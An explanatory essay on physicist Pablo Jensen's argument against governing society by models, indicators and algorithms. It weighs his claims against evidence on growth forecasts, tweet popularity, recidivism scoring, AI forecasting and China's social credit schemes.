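# Pablo Jensen on governing society by indicators and algorithms

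## Who is Pablo Jensen, and what is he arguing against?

Pablo Jensen is a physicist at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and at the École normale supérieure de Lyon. He spent about fifteen years applying the tools of theoretical physics to social questions before publishing a book in 2018 arguing that society does not fit into equations. He argues against steering people or public services by the output of models, scores or rankings, a practice others call algorithmic governance. A finance ministry does this when it builds a budget on a growth forecast, and an education ministry does it when it judges schools by their place in a league table. When CNRS News interviewed Jensen about the book in *Why Society Cannot Be Modeled* (2018), police in some US cities were already using PredPol, a crime-prediction program, to help deploy patrols.

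A social model is a set of equations or a simulation meant to reproduce how people behave together. An indicator is a single number that stands for a complex social fact, as gross domestic product (GDP) stands for the output of an economy. An algorithm is a fixed sequence of steps that turns data into a result; the algorithms discussed here turn data about people into a prediction, a score or a rank. Jensen does not object to counting itself, and in the same interview he defended some indicators as a check on the power of experts.

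### A modeller's career

Jensen first worked in condensed-matter physics, the study of solids and liquids. In January 1993, as he recalls, he left Lyon for a postdoctoral year in Gene Stanley's team at Boston University to learn numerical modelling, which few French researchers then practised. When he left, some experiments on nano-aggregates, tiny clusters of matter deposited on a surface, flatly contradicted the models that he and his colleagues were developing. A physicist faced with such a contradiction can revise the model, or clean up the experiment and try again. Much of Jensen's later writing is about the second option and what it would mean to clean up a society in the same way.

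Jensen headed the Complex Systems Institute in Lyon from 2007 to 2015, which brings together more than 200 scientists from seven institutions, according to ASTP, a European association for knowledge transfer. A complex system has many parts that interact so closely that it is hard to work out how the whole will behave from how the parts behave.

He built social models himself. One, which he and his colleagues published in 2009, resembles a famous model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which simulated residents end up segregated even though they would all like a mixed neighbourhood. Jensen's group added a "tax" that sets how far each resident takes the general welfare into account. When the tax is high, the city stays mixed and the residents' satisfaction reaches its maximum. As the tax falls, the city tips into segregation, and satisfaction stays low however hard the residents try to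 improve their lot. In *Page de Pablo Jensen*, he says that such toy models do little to explain social reality but can correct a bad intuition, such as the belief that a segregated town must have racist inhabitants.

He also worked on records of what people had done. He and his colleagues, including transport economists, analysed every journey made on Lyon's shared bicycles between May 2005 and December 2007, about 13 million trips. They compared the distance ridden with the distance by the official road network, and estimated that about 30% of riders took one-way streets the wrong way or used the pavement. Riders averaged 13.5 km/h, but their shortcuts made this equivalent to 15 km/h on the permitted route. Cars in European towns average between 10 and 15 km/h. On a companion page, *Page de Pablo Jensen*, Jensen presents this work, which needed no theory of human nature, as research into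 how people use the bicycles.

The other influence was Bruno Latour, the sociologist and philosopher of science, who directed the médialab at Sciences Po in Paris. Jensen worked with Latour's group, and in 2012 they published a joint paper in the *British Journal of Sociology*. Jensen describes the project as reversing the approach of physicists, who start with individuals made as simple as possible and try to get complicated collective structures out of them. The collaboration started from the idea that people are complex and varied, and that they simplify themselves when they interact and build institutions.

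This background makes Jensen's criticism of social models more credible, because he knows from experience how modellers choose their assumptions. It lends less support to his claims about the state and the market, where he relies on historians, economists and philosophers as a well-read layman.

### The texts, in order

In *The Misery and Splendours of Sociophysics*, Jensen (2014) was still fairly gentle with his colleagues in sociophysics, the branch of physics that models social behaviour. He admitted that they can be annoying, for instance when one of them used elegant, wholly unrealistic equations in *Le Monde* to explain a run of close elections. But he asked for some tolerance, because slightly mad work had founded disciplines before. He wanted physicists, computer scientists and social scientists to work together on new tools for the flood of digital data, and he wanted citizens to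 have more control over its effects.

*Pourquoi la société ne se laisse pas mettre en équations* (Jensen, 2018; roughly, "why society won't be put into equations") is harsher. It compares cases of quantified social life, one by one, with the successes of physics. *The politics of physicists' social models* (Jensen, 2019), a short paper in a physics journal of the French Academy of Sciences, makes the political criticism explicit. Jensen points out that physicists have always had to "tame" the world inside laboratories before their models applied to it. He suggests that social modelling might therefore go together with taming people, which the French abstract calls a worrying political project.

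In 2021 he turned to artificial intelligence with *Deep earnings*, a small book about the intellectual debt that the inventor of an early neural network acknowledged to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Springer has published another of his books, *Your Life in Numbers*, in English. A 2014 biography by the Berlin arts centre HKW (HKW's *Pablo Jensen*) also lists him as a columnist for several periodicals, including *Le Monde diplomatique*.

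Jensen's position had shifted again by the autumn of 2022. In a lecture, *Méthodes numériques en physique et en sciences sociales*, Jensen (2022) repeated the case against social prediction, then asked whether AI might provide tools for economic planning, since it can draw on rich data where markets use only prices. In March 2023 he turned to ecology. In a talk in Rennes, *Quelles sciences fondamentales pour l'Anthropocène*, Jensen (2023) asked what kinds of science would suit a civilisation that has run into the limits of the planet. The texts on models and algorithms run from 2014 to 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT.

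### From Laplace to the world simulator

Jensen's 2018 book treats the wish to calculate society as part of an older search for something to hold society together. Religion served this purpose until the wars of the sixteenth century discredited it as a basis for political authority. Thomas Hobbes, impressed by Galileo's new science of motion, then tried to derive the right political order from observed human nature. Jensen thinks this approach fails because biologically identical humans have formed societies as different as ancient Egypt, hunting tribes and modern states, so biology cannot determine which political order is correct.

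Numbers offered another basis. Pierre-Simon de Laplace, the astronomer and mathematician who was briefly a minister under Napoleon, wanted to know the population of France without paying for a full census. He assumed that the number of births per inhabitant was about the same everywhere and checked this in about thirty carefully chosen districts. Parish registers gave him the number of births for the whole country. If the sampled districts had 28 inhabitants for every birth in a year, and the registers recorded a million births that year, the population would be about 28 million. The method needs a stable ratio and a good sample, and it does not explain why people have children.

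The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quételet made a much stronger claim, that humanity in the mass obeys laws like those of physics. He had noticed that national totals of suicides and crimes barely changed from one year to the next, even though nobody could foresee an individual case. In 1835 he published an essay on "social physics". He hoped for a social mechanics that was as rigorous as Laplace's celestial mechanics and that could be used to govern populations. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson similarly compared the steadiness of conviction rates in criminal trials to Newton's law of inertia. Social statistics also influenced physics when James Clerk Maxwell, who had read Quételet, borrowed the idea of looking at aggregates to work out how the speeds of atoms are distributed in a gas.

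The step from regularity to law is the weak point. A steady total supports a guess about next year if nothing much changes, but a minister wants to know what will happen when the government changes something, and the total can't show that. Jensen called this step an audacious extrapolation, though he also credited Quételet with inspiring Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology.

Before states could count their inhabitants, they also had to introduce land registers, common units of measurement, a common language and fixed family names. Jensen compares this investment to building a road or rail network, and notes that states imposed it partly by force. He also grants that it brought hygiene and social inclusion. Public budgets grew from under 10% of national wealth in 1800 to around 50% today.

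The high point in France came after 1945. Claude Gruson, who later directed the national statistics institute INSEE, wanted planning to "programme hope" after the barbarity of the war. He meant this planning to be democratic. Data and calculation would make an opaque world understandable, citizens would openly debate the options, and elected leaders would then choose. In practice, the government steered the country with economic models that forecast growth from household savings, business confidence and investment, while transport ministry engineers laid out motorways and high-speed rail lines according to the traffic they expected.

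Jensen views this period largely favourably. He credits central planning with undeniable progress, including the extension of health care and education to the whole of society. He does not compare France with countries that planned less, so it is hard to say how much of this progress was due to planning. He also mentions another cause, the existence of a communist bloc, which inspired social struggles and strengthened the position of workers in the West.

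Jensen contrasts Gruson's scheme with a disaster in Tanzania. Between 1973 and 1976 the government forced five million peasants to settle in large standardised farms modelled on Soviet collectives. The design ignored local soils and family circumstances. It turned experienced farmers into unskilled labourers, and production collapsed. *Wider than the Sky*, an English version of the same chapter, takes the case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a study of failed state schemes. Jensen blames the combination of a supposedly universal plan and an authoritarian central power. Gruson shared the Tanzanian planners' faith in rational organisation, but his scheme included a public debate, and people could refuse. According to Jensen, this whole style of government declined from the 1970s, partly because of its own success. Economies had become too complicated to plan, and better-educated citizens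 were more willing to oppose the state's projects.

Digital data revived the ambition. FuturICT, a proposal by several hundred researchers from about ten European countries, was one of six finalists in a competition for a billion euros of European funding, but did not win. The researchers attributed financial crises, wars and epidemics to human behaviour that science did not understand well enough. They promised a "Living Earth Simulator", a virtual world society in which governments could try out policies before adopting them. A "Planetary Nervous System" of sensors would supply it with real-time data on individuals and the environment. One stated aim was to uncover the hidden laws beneath society, which had also been Quételet's aim.

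The reasoning followed a respectable example from physics. Because physicists know the laws that govern atoms, they can invent an alloy on a computer and test cheaply whether it might help turn carbon dioxide into fuel. Jensen accepts this but argues that the approach doesn't carry over to society, because people are not "social atoms", units with fixed inner traits that explain what they do. He acknowledges that FuturICT is an extreme case, and his quotations come from the project's own publicity. The project shows how ambitious social modelling could become and how close it came to receiving substantial funding, but it is not evidence that most modellers believe in a simulator of everything.

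### Three kinds of quantification

Researchers turn social life into numbers in several ways, including simulated societies, and Jensen does not judge them all alike. He takes his standard from Alain Desrosières, a historian of statistics, who wrote of making "things that hold", meaning knowledge that can withstand colleagues' objections, fits with other knowledge, and can bring people to agreement.

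To simulate a society, a researcher assumes rules for how people behave, lets the simulated people interact, and observes the outcome. The cases in the 2018 book include an economic model of how a French labour law would affect employment and an epidemiological model of pandemic risk.

Statistics that look for causes start from observations of real society. Women earn less than men, for example, and statisticians try to separate the effect of discrimination from that of differences in working hours or qualifications. Researchers have also estimated that fine particles kill 48,000 people a year in France, although nobody can identify which deaths they caused. Researchers make such estimates by comparing death rates under different levels of pollution and allowing for other differences. Someone can dispute the comparison without having to accept or reject a theory of how society works as a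 whole.

An indicator, such as GDP, a school's rank or the number of crimes a police station has solved, records a few aspects of a situation that somebody judged relevant and leaves out the rest. It doesn't simulate or explain the situation, but it gives people with different impressions the same figure to argue about. Jensen connects the spread of such numbers with benchmarking, a practice governments took from business, and with a neoliberal state that treats citizens as isolated competitors and steers them with incentives and league tables.

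The book presents these methods from most to least ambitious. Since virtual societies are unreliable, Jensen proposes to analyse the real one. Causes are hard to disentangle there, so he turns to describing a few important features well enough for people to coordinate. Keeping the methods separate matters when judging his argument, because a failed simulation of the economy is no evidence against the estimate of deaths from pollution.

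### Neural networks

Machine learning fits awkwardly into this scheme. Like statistics, it starts from real data, but it usually produces a prediction without an explanation, and Jensen described it in 2022 as close to a black box. Its main tool is the neural network, a web of simple units that pass numbers to one another along connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights.

Jensen (2021), in *Deep earnings*, explains the principle with the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. Take an image made of two squares. One input neuron watches each square and has the value 1 if the square is black and 0 if it is white. An output neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and switches on if the sum is at least 1. The task is to switch on whenever either square is black. Both weights start at 0, so when the trainer shows an image with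 only the lower square black, the sum is 0 and the machine wrongly stays off. It then corrects itself by a rule:

change in weight = −error × value of the input neuron

The error is the answer given minus the right answer, here 0 − 1 = −1. The lower neuron's weight therefore rises by 1, while the upper neuron's weight stays at 0 because that neuron was inactive. After another mistake, with only the upper square black, the upper neuron's weight also rises to 1. From then on the machine answers correctly every time, although nobody has written the rule "either square" into it.

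Later networks stack many layers of neurons and adjust millions of weights, but they too learn by correcting themselves towards a goal. This goal is called the objective function, the quantity that a learning system is built to maximize or minimize. For the Perceptron, it is the number of wrong answers. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, it was success in games the program played against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules of chess define winning, but a school system or an employment office has no such rule, so somebody has to choose the quantity. Jensen raised the same difficulty with Hayek's claim that market prices benefit the system, asking whom they benefit and who decides. He also calls chess a "framed" world, closed and stable enough for a network to master, and doubts that ordinary social life is anything like it.

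## Why does he doubt that models and algorithms can predict society?

Jensen thinks physicists can predict so much because some things in nature stay the same while everything around them changes. He finds nothing comparable in society. He supports this view with a toy model of his own and other people's studies of growth forecasts, tweets and criminal reoffending. Those studies show that social prediction is hard, but they mostly support a weaker conclusion than his.

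### A stable core

Climate models also contain a huge number of variables, so complexity alone can't explain why social models do badly. Climate scientists have the advantage of conservation laws, which require energy and momentum to balance. Jensen argued in 2019 that these laws give their predictions a framework that holds over long periods and under changed conditions. Economists have accounting identities, such as the fact that every euro spent is a euro somebody receives, but these don't determine how much people will spend.

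Jensen's favourite comparison is with chemistry. A carbon atom stays a carbon atom whether it is in petrol or in carbon dioxide, because chemical reactions involve only the electrons, and breaking the nucleus would take far more energy. A chemist can therefore learn something about carbon in one experiment and rely on it in the next. In the 2018 interview with CNRS News, Jensen compared our actions to the electrons and our deep characteristics to the nucleus, but said that no clear line separates the two in people. Someone may do one thing today and the opposite tomorrow, depending on the situation and who they are with.

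Jensen argues against treating people as "social atoms". Economists often simulate interactions between people by giving each person a fixed utility function, a formula for how satisfied that person would be with each outcome. Jensen objects that the fixed formula assumes the stability that is in doubt. He draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who pointed out that humans are born helpless and dependent on others, and that their beliefs and hopes come out of their dealings with other people. On this view, a model can't start from isolated individuals because people were never isolated.

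In CNRS slides from 2019, Jensen compares social life to a moving fluid with whirlpools that keep their shape for a while, but only by changing with the flow. This inertia is why the forecast "tomorrow will be like today" often works, but, like Quételet's steady totals, that forecast is little help when society itself changes. Newton's second law, dv/dt = F/m, describes how the velocity v of a body of mass m changes under any force F, including one that nobody has tried yet. According to Jensen, social scientists have no such rule.

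### Context, and people who answer back

Physicists can also measure forces one at a time and add them up, but social causes often can't be combined this way. In Jensen's example, a strike can start if a firm introduces new technology while wages stagnate, or if it abolishes overtime while outsourcing work. Stagnant wages alone won't start the strike, and it may break out even when wages are rising. The same cause can even have opposite effects. A high floor raises the price of a flat if the building has a lift and lowers it if there isn't one. In the CNRS slides, unemployment rises with age among well-educated people and falls with age among the poorly educated.

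For this reason he distrusts models built on a single "essential" mechanism, even elegant ones. Rémi Louf and Marc Barthélemy, for example, used congestion alone to explain why large cities have several employment centres. In their model, as traffic grows, it becomes worth taking a slightly worse-paid job closer to home. The model fits data from 9,000 US cities. But firms also cluster to exchange goods and information, and shops cluster to attract customers. Jensen argues that models built on these other mechanisms could fit equally well, because the data are too noisy to tell them apart. He recommends methods that look for combinations of causes, such as the qualitative comparative analysis that some sociologists use.

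A statistician could fairly answer the example of the flat by adding the lift to the model. Given enough sales, the model will learn that height adds value in buildings with a lift and subtracts it in those without. More data helps when the relevant circumstances are known and keep recurring. Jensen's claim that the problems "cannot be solved simply by more data" is convincing only where the circumstances are new or nobody knows which ones matter.

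The argument is also convincing where the forecast itself changes the circumstances. Social scientists call this reflexivity. Unlike atoms, people can learn of a prediction or a measure and change their behaviour because of it. If a navigation app predicts a jam on the ring road, drivers may take another route and prevent it. If economists predict a recession, firms may cut investment and help to bring it about. Past data can't establish how people will respond to a new forecast, although a forecaster can sometimes estimate the response, or avoid it by keeping the forecast secret. Jensen lists reflexivity among his reasons in talks from 2019 to 2022 but offers little evidence of how large the effect is.

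### Schelling's city, worked through

Jensen's own mathematical contribution concerns a simplified version of Schelling's segregation model. A city has many blocks, each with the same number of sites, and agents occupy 40% of the sites, so the average density is 0.4. All the agents are alike and want a half-full block. If ρ is the density of an agent's block, the agent's utility u is

u = 2ρ when ρ is at most 0.5, and u = 2(1 − ρ) when ρ is above 0.5.

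An agent's utility is 0 in an empty or full block and 1 in a half-full block. At each step, the computer randomly picks an agent and a free site in another block, and the agent moves if its own utility would rise.

All the agents could have the maximum utility of 1 if they half-filled 80% of the blocks and left the rest empty. An example with two blocks of 100 sites and 40 agents in each shows why this doesn't happen. Every agent starts with a utility of 0.8. One agent moves across and gains a little, because the new block now holds 41. The block it left now holds 39, so its former neighbours are slightly worse off and have more reason to follow. Agents keep moving even after the second block has passed the ideal of 50, because a crowded block still gives them more utility than a nearly empty one. In the end all 80 share one block with a utility of 0.4 each, half of what they started with.

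In a city with many blocks, some of the crowding spreads out. Jensen and his colleagues found the end point using a quantity they call the link, which works like a running total of the gains agents make as they enter the blocks one by one. Each move changes the link by exactly the mover's gain, without counting the neighbours' losses. Agents move only when they gain, so the link rises until it can rise no further.

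For one block, the link is proportional to the area under the utility curve from 0 up to the block's density. When ρ is above 0.5 this area is 2ρ − ρ² − 0.5. The number of agents is fixed, so denser blocks mean fewer occupied blocks, and the total link is proportional to the area divided by ρ:

2 − ρ − 1/(2ρ)

This is largest when ρ = 1/√2, about 0.707. The agents therefore crowd into about 57% of the blocks and leave the others empty. Their average utility is 2(1 − 0.707), or about 0.586, when it could have been 1.

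In *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (2018), Jensen, Matreux and colleagues then added a few altruists, who move only if the city's total utility rises. An altruist will leave a crowded block even if its own utility falls, because so many neighbours benefit. The altruists gather in one sparse block until it is full enough to attract egoists from the crowded blocks. Egoists move in, the altruists leave for another sparse block, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle leaves the crowded blocks a little less full, until they are half full and everyone's utility is 1.

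This takes only enough altruists to half-fill one block, however large the city is. With Q blocks and an average density of 0.4, the share of altruists needed is 1/(2 × 0.4 × Q), or 1.25/Q. In a city of 1,000 blocks with 200 sites each, 100 altruists among 80,000 residents would be enough. In the simulations, the city reached the optimum with fewer than 1% altruists.

Jensen takes only the correction about racism and segregated towns from the original model. Adding altruists shows that the model is also fragile, so writers who cited Schelling to argue that segregation is inevitable were too hasty. Jensen and his colleagues avoided drawing a positive lesson for town planners. They wrote that real residents anticipate what others will do and disagree about what the best outcome would be.

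Later work makes the result look even more fragile. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020), in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*, connected the blocks in a star pattern instead of a regular grid. Egoists alone could then reach the optimum, and adding altruists gradually lowered average utility. So before predicting anything, a modeller would need to know the layout of the city and, to within a fraction of a percent, the mix of motives among its residents. But this is a toy model that nobody fitted to a real town. Its fragility doesn't prove that other social models have the same weakness, though it is a good reason to test them for it.

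### Growth forecasts

Jensen's first evidence about real predictions comes from economics. In 2018 he said that economists' growth models are barely more reliable than assuming that next year's growth will equal this year's. That assumption, called a naive forecast, is a sensible minimum standard because a model that can't beat it doesn't improve the prediction.

His source is Jobert and Persyn's *Quelques constats sur les prévisions conjoncturelles de la croissance française* (2012), which studies forecasts of French growth in the first decade of this century. They compared the forecasts of the statistics institute INSEE with the "Consensus", which combines the forecasts of many institutions, and with a naive forecast equal to the last known growth rate. INSEE's forecasts were the most accurate, followed by the Consensus and then the naive forecast. Jensen says the professionals "barely"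 improved on the naive forecast, but a finance minister might well care about a small improvement.

Jobert and Persyn also found that the quarterly Consensus forecasts were systematically too optimistic, possibly because of how the individual forecasts were combined. This bias differs from a lack of stable laws because forecasters who know about it can correct for it. Their finding that the institutions disagreed more as a contraction approached fits Jensen's argument better. Governments most need to know what is coming at such times, when "the same as last year" is also most likely to be wrong.

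### Tweets

Jensen also told CNRS News that it is almost impossible to predict the success of a particular tweet. The most thorough test he cites is by Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They collected 852 million tweets with web links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tried to predict the number of retweets in the last week. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

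A tweet's content was nearly useless for prediction, with an R² below 0.05 even when the model included the past success of the same link. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of retweets of the user's last 200 tweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on a smaller set with complete information. That average alone predicted almost as well as all the other variables combined.

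In the 2019 slides Jensen summed this up as 20% plus another 20% from past success, and concluded that it was no better than "tomorrow = today". This is roughly right, but "almost impossible" is too strong for a model that accounts for nearly half the variation. Martin and colleagues also mention an earlier Twitter model that explained only about a third of the variation between individual tweets, though its average predictions matched actual averages almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98). An advertiser buying thousands of tweets could use such a model, but someone posting a single tweet couldn't learn much from it.

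Their most interesting result comes from a simulated network of 7 million users, which they built so that they could know all the starting conditions. Messages spread through it like an infection. With perfect knowledge and equally appealing messages, R² reached 0.93. When appeal varied by just 15% between messages, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, even with perfect knowledge. Chance was enough to cause this drop, because an early retweet by a well-connected user can greatly increase how far a message spreads.

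This supports Jensen's conclusion, but for a different reason than his. The artificial users were the simplest kind of social atoms, with fixed traits and no ability to react to a forecast, yet their collective behaviour was still hard to predict. Even if people did have a stable core, some outcomes would still depend on luck. Martin and colleagues add that they studied only one platform and one measure of success, and that they can't rule out better predictors in future. They also warn against concluding that predictive modelling is useless in general because it fails to predict extreme events.

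### Reoffending

Jensen's summary departs furthest from the evidence when he discusses recidivism, the question of whether an offender will commit another crime. He relied on Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), which examined COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to assess defendants. The researchers paid 400 people online to each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guess who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A simple formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, which uses 137. The two inputs were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

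Jensen's report that the algorithms did no better than human intuition is fair. He added that human intuition is scarcely more accurate than chance, but the participants and COMPAS both did clearly better than chance. Police re-arrested 48% of these defendants, so someone who always predicted no re-arrest would have been right in 52% of cases. The participants did ten percentage points better than that and COMPAS did thirteen points better, though this accuracy is still a poor basis for locking someone up.

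Two years later, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, with nearly the same result. People were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The researchers then changed the conditions. In the original study, participants learned after every guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Participants also saw only a few highly relevant facts, and almost half of the defendants did reoffend. In three other sets of cases, where reoffending was rarer, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people.

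In one of these comparisons, a naive forecast would have done as well as COMPAS. The re-arrest rate for violent crime was 11%, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 89% of the time. COMPAS was also right 89% of the time, and people without feedback only 60%. Lin and colleagues therefore tested whether people and algorithms could rank defendants by risk. Among people on probation in a southwestern state, the half that participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, barely better than the 50% expected from picking at random. The half that an established risk checklist ranked as riskiest included 74%, and the figure for the researchers' own statistical model was 80%.

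The earlier researchers contested these results, Scientific American reported, and the human guessers were again members of the public, not judges. But Lin and colleagues also cite a review of 41 studies in which statistical methods reliably beat human judgement on a range of outcomes. Jensen's claim that algorithms do no better than people is true under the conditions of the 2018 experiment, but not under conditions closer to those of a court. A weaker version of his broader doubt still holds, because a score that ranks a group reasonably well is still wrong about many individuals.

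### Prediction since 2020

The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, was a harder test of whether models can predict individual lives. The organisers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child and had thousands of facts about each. They asked 160 research teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and material hardship. The best models reached an R² of only about 0.2 on those two outcomes and about 0.05 on the others, hardly better than a simple formula with four inputs. These results fit Jensen's argument well, although the methods are now six years old.

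In CNRS slides from 2020, Jensen wrote that neural networks "do not predict, only reproduce the past", and are fine for a "framed" world such as chess. The first claim is wrong about AI in December 2026. AI systems have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they couldn't have copied those proofs from past work. Mathematics is still a framed world in his sense, because the rules are fixed and a computer can check the answer. Framed worlds have turned out to include far more than board games, but success in them doesn't show that AI can predict whether a particular teenager will finish school.

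Forecasts of real events are a better test, because unforeseen factors can affect the outcome. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many questions. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than 0.25 on questions from a live tournament. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists later scores from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions. Models from 2024 scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions. The general public scored 0.121, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, scored 0.096.

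Much stronger models have come out since, so AI today can do at least as well as these figures show. The figures already contradict Jensen's 2018 statement that going beyond trivial predictions is "simply unfeasible". Both people and machines can give useful probabilities for some events. They forecast one question at a time, often using recent news, and without the general theory of society that FuturICT promised.

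Other researchers have returned to something like the social atom. They give a language model a person's attributes and past survey answers, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. One collection of these "digital twins" covers more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) describes their predictive performance so far as mixed. Here too, the predictions need to be compared with a naive forecast, which gives every twin the average answer of the whole sample, to see whether the personal details improve on it. Without that comparison, twins could reproduce a country's average opinion very well while capturing almost nothing specific to the people they are meant to copy.

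## Who gains power when society is modelled from a centre?

A model that predicts badly can still influence how a government treats people. Jensen doubts the accuracy of social modelling, and he also objects to it on political grounds. He thinks it strengthens the centre, meaning the state, company or research group that collects data about others and acts on them from outside.

### Politics in the assumptions

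Every modeller has to leave things out. Jensen argued in 2019 that choosing what to leave out of a social model is also political, because different simplifications lead to different explanations and so to different remedies. The residents in Schelling's model only react to how full a block is. They never discuss the result, form an association or change the rules. Only the researcher sees the whole city, so only the researcher can work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

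Jensen likens the individuals in social models to workers in a factory run on Frederick Taylor's principles, where managers prescribe every movement. James Scott, whose study of failed state schemes is also Jensen's source for the Tanzanian case, compared such workers to molecules of an organism "whose brain is elsewhere". Modellers often call their method "bottom-up" because they start from individuals, and Jensen finds it ironic that it leads to top-down politics. A centre that wants to steer a population needs people like those in the models, who are standardised and interact in simple ways.

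Jensen's counterexample is Ginga, the vocal group he sings in, which has twelve members and no leader. When they disagree about whether to record in a studio or concentrate on concerts, or about how strictly to follow the music, they argue it out and write their decisions into an annotated score that everyone then respects. The singers simplify themselves too, since each brings only a small part of their life to the group, but they decide together how to do it. The example shows that twelve people can manage this by talking, but not how a city of a million could.

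A model's assumptions also determine its politics less than Jensen suggests. A researcher can simulate residents who can't talk to each other without believing that real residents can't. Anyone can read the result, and people who learn that their separate moves may segregate a town against everyone's wishes have a reason to organise. Jensen uses the model to correct intuitions in this way. His criticism is more convincing when those at the centre keep the data and the model to themselves.

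### Acting at a distance

The CNRS slides from 2020 summarise Latour's 1988 essay on the politics of explanation. Latour imagines two places, A and B. People who stay in B and know their way around have a practice and need nothing from A. People in A who don't care about B can have a theory with no connection to it. Explanation becomes necessary when someone in A wants to act in B, because that requires a reliable way to go back and forth.

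An adviser in a local employment office helps a jobseeker by knowing the person and the firms nearby. The minister in the capital knows neither, but the ministry could make every office sort jobseekers into the same categories, calculate which kinds of people find work, and send back rules about whom to help first. The minister could then act on thousands of people at once. The adviser would have less say than before, even if they know that the calculation is wrong about someone.

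Jensen concludes that explanation strengthens centres and diminishes the places they explain. This is plausible for the minister and the adviser, but people at the edge don't always lose when power shifts towards the centre. The jobseeker could gain, for instance, if the adviser had been playing favourites.

### Taming the tiger

Standard categories are a mild form of what Jensen calls taming. He argues that physicists seldom apply their models to the world as they find it. Quantum theory predicted the behaviour of semiconductors in 1931, and researchers at Bell Laboratories later calculated how to make semiconductor amplifiers, but the real devices failed. The researchers needed extremely pure materials before the transistor worked in the late 1940s, and manufacturers still need clean rooms.

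Jensen compares the way scientists tame the world to turning a wild tiger into a circus tiger that leaps through a burning hoop. The trainer picks out a few of the tiger's possible leaps and makes them repeatable, at great expense in equipment and institutions. The tiger is still real and can't be made to do just anything, but its act reveals little about how tigers behave in the jungle. Because scientists also choose which behaviours to make repeatable, they are partly responsible for the direction in which they have tamed the world. The tiger also often dreams of returning to the jungle, meaning that what has been tamed can escape control. In his 2022 lecture, Jensen described the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, when no procedure covered what was happening and the plant's director lost contact with the outside world.

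Jensen then applies the argument to society. Physicists get reliable models by transforming the objects they study, while social models are unreliable because people remain wild. Someone would have to tame people to make the models relevant. Jensen wrote that this might improve the predictions, but he wasn't sure he wanted to contribute.

The premise about physics is too broad, because astronomers used Newton's theory to predict unknown planets without taming them. Jensen points out in the same lecture that weather forecasts beat the naive forecasts that tomorrow will be like today or will match the thirty-year average for the date. Meteorologists standardised their data without taming the atmosphere. Jensen can reply that the atmosphere obeys conservation laws and people don't. But some social forecasts also beat naive ones without anyone taming the population, so although taming can make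 people more predictable, it isn't necessary for predicting them.

Taming people, or making them more predictable, can be harmless. Drivers who stop at red lights have become more predictable, and most of them welcome this. Jensen worries about a centre imposing uniformity for its own purposes, and he gave China as an example.

### What China's social credit system does

In 2019 Jensen described social credit as a system under development that aimed to track people and use money to reward "good social behavior" and punish bad behaviour. His only reference was a 2018 article in *Wired*. The slides from 2020 also list it as a case of AI serving a centralised state.

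China's social credit is several systems. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* distinguishes blacklists for serious breaches of the law, a government-run financial credit register, commercial scores from technology firms, and schemes in which city governments reward and punish behaviour. Only 19 of about 330 cities had a scheme of the last kind. Chinese citizens also confuse the systems. Liu Xinhai, a columnist for the business outlet Caixin, complained in *"信用中国"包治所有信用问题？* (2026) that people who don't know which kind of credit problem they have go to the wrong office or fall for firms that promise to launder their records.

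China has no single national score for individuals. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the Berlin research institute MERICS, the original plan did not include one, and by 2022 local authorities had ended the points-based pilots that went beyond the law or had made them voluntary. The guidelines that China issued in March 2025 still don't create a universal score, according to Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025).

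There was at least one important exception to MERICS's summary, a north-eastern city of a million people that the government considered a national model. The Stanford brief reports a study of the city by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, who call it "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. Every adult in Meritown started with 1,000 points; 124 rules added points and 265 took them away. People with the top grade got discounts on heating, and the police monitored those with the lowest.

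About two thirds of the punishable acts were already against some law or regulation. Punishing the rest extended the local government's authority into morals and politics. Political acts made up the largest share of the 71 "severe" offences, which lowered a person's grade at once. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Officials could also change the rules as their priorities changed. During the pandemic they took 10 points from people without masks and gave 100 for helping with disease control.

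This is much closer to Jensen's description, and in one respect worse, because the scheme punished complaints, which he didn't mention. But the scheme is a list of rules and points. Traffic police and banks supplied some of the data, and neighbourhood committees reported matters such as how people disposed of rubbish. The study describes no model of society that the scheme was meant to make more accurate, and it doesn't show that residents became easier to predict. The scheme may even have made some behaviour less informative. Public servants had to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and from 2020 they could earn them only by volunteering, so their volunteering no longer revealed much about their public spirit.

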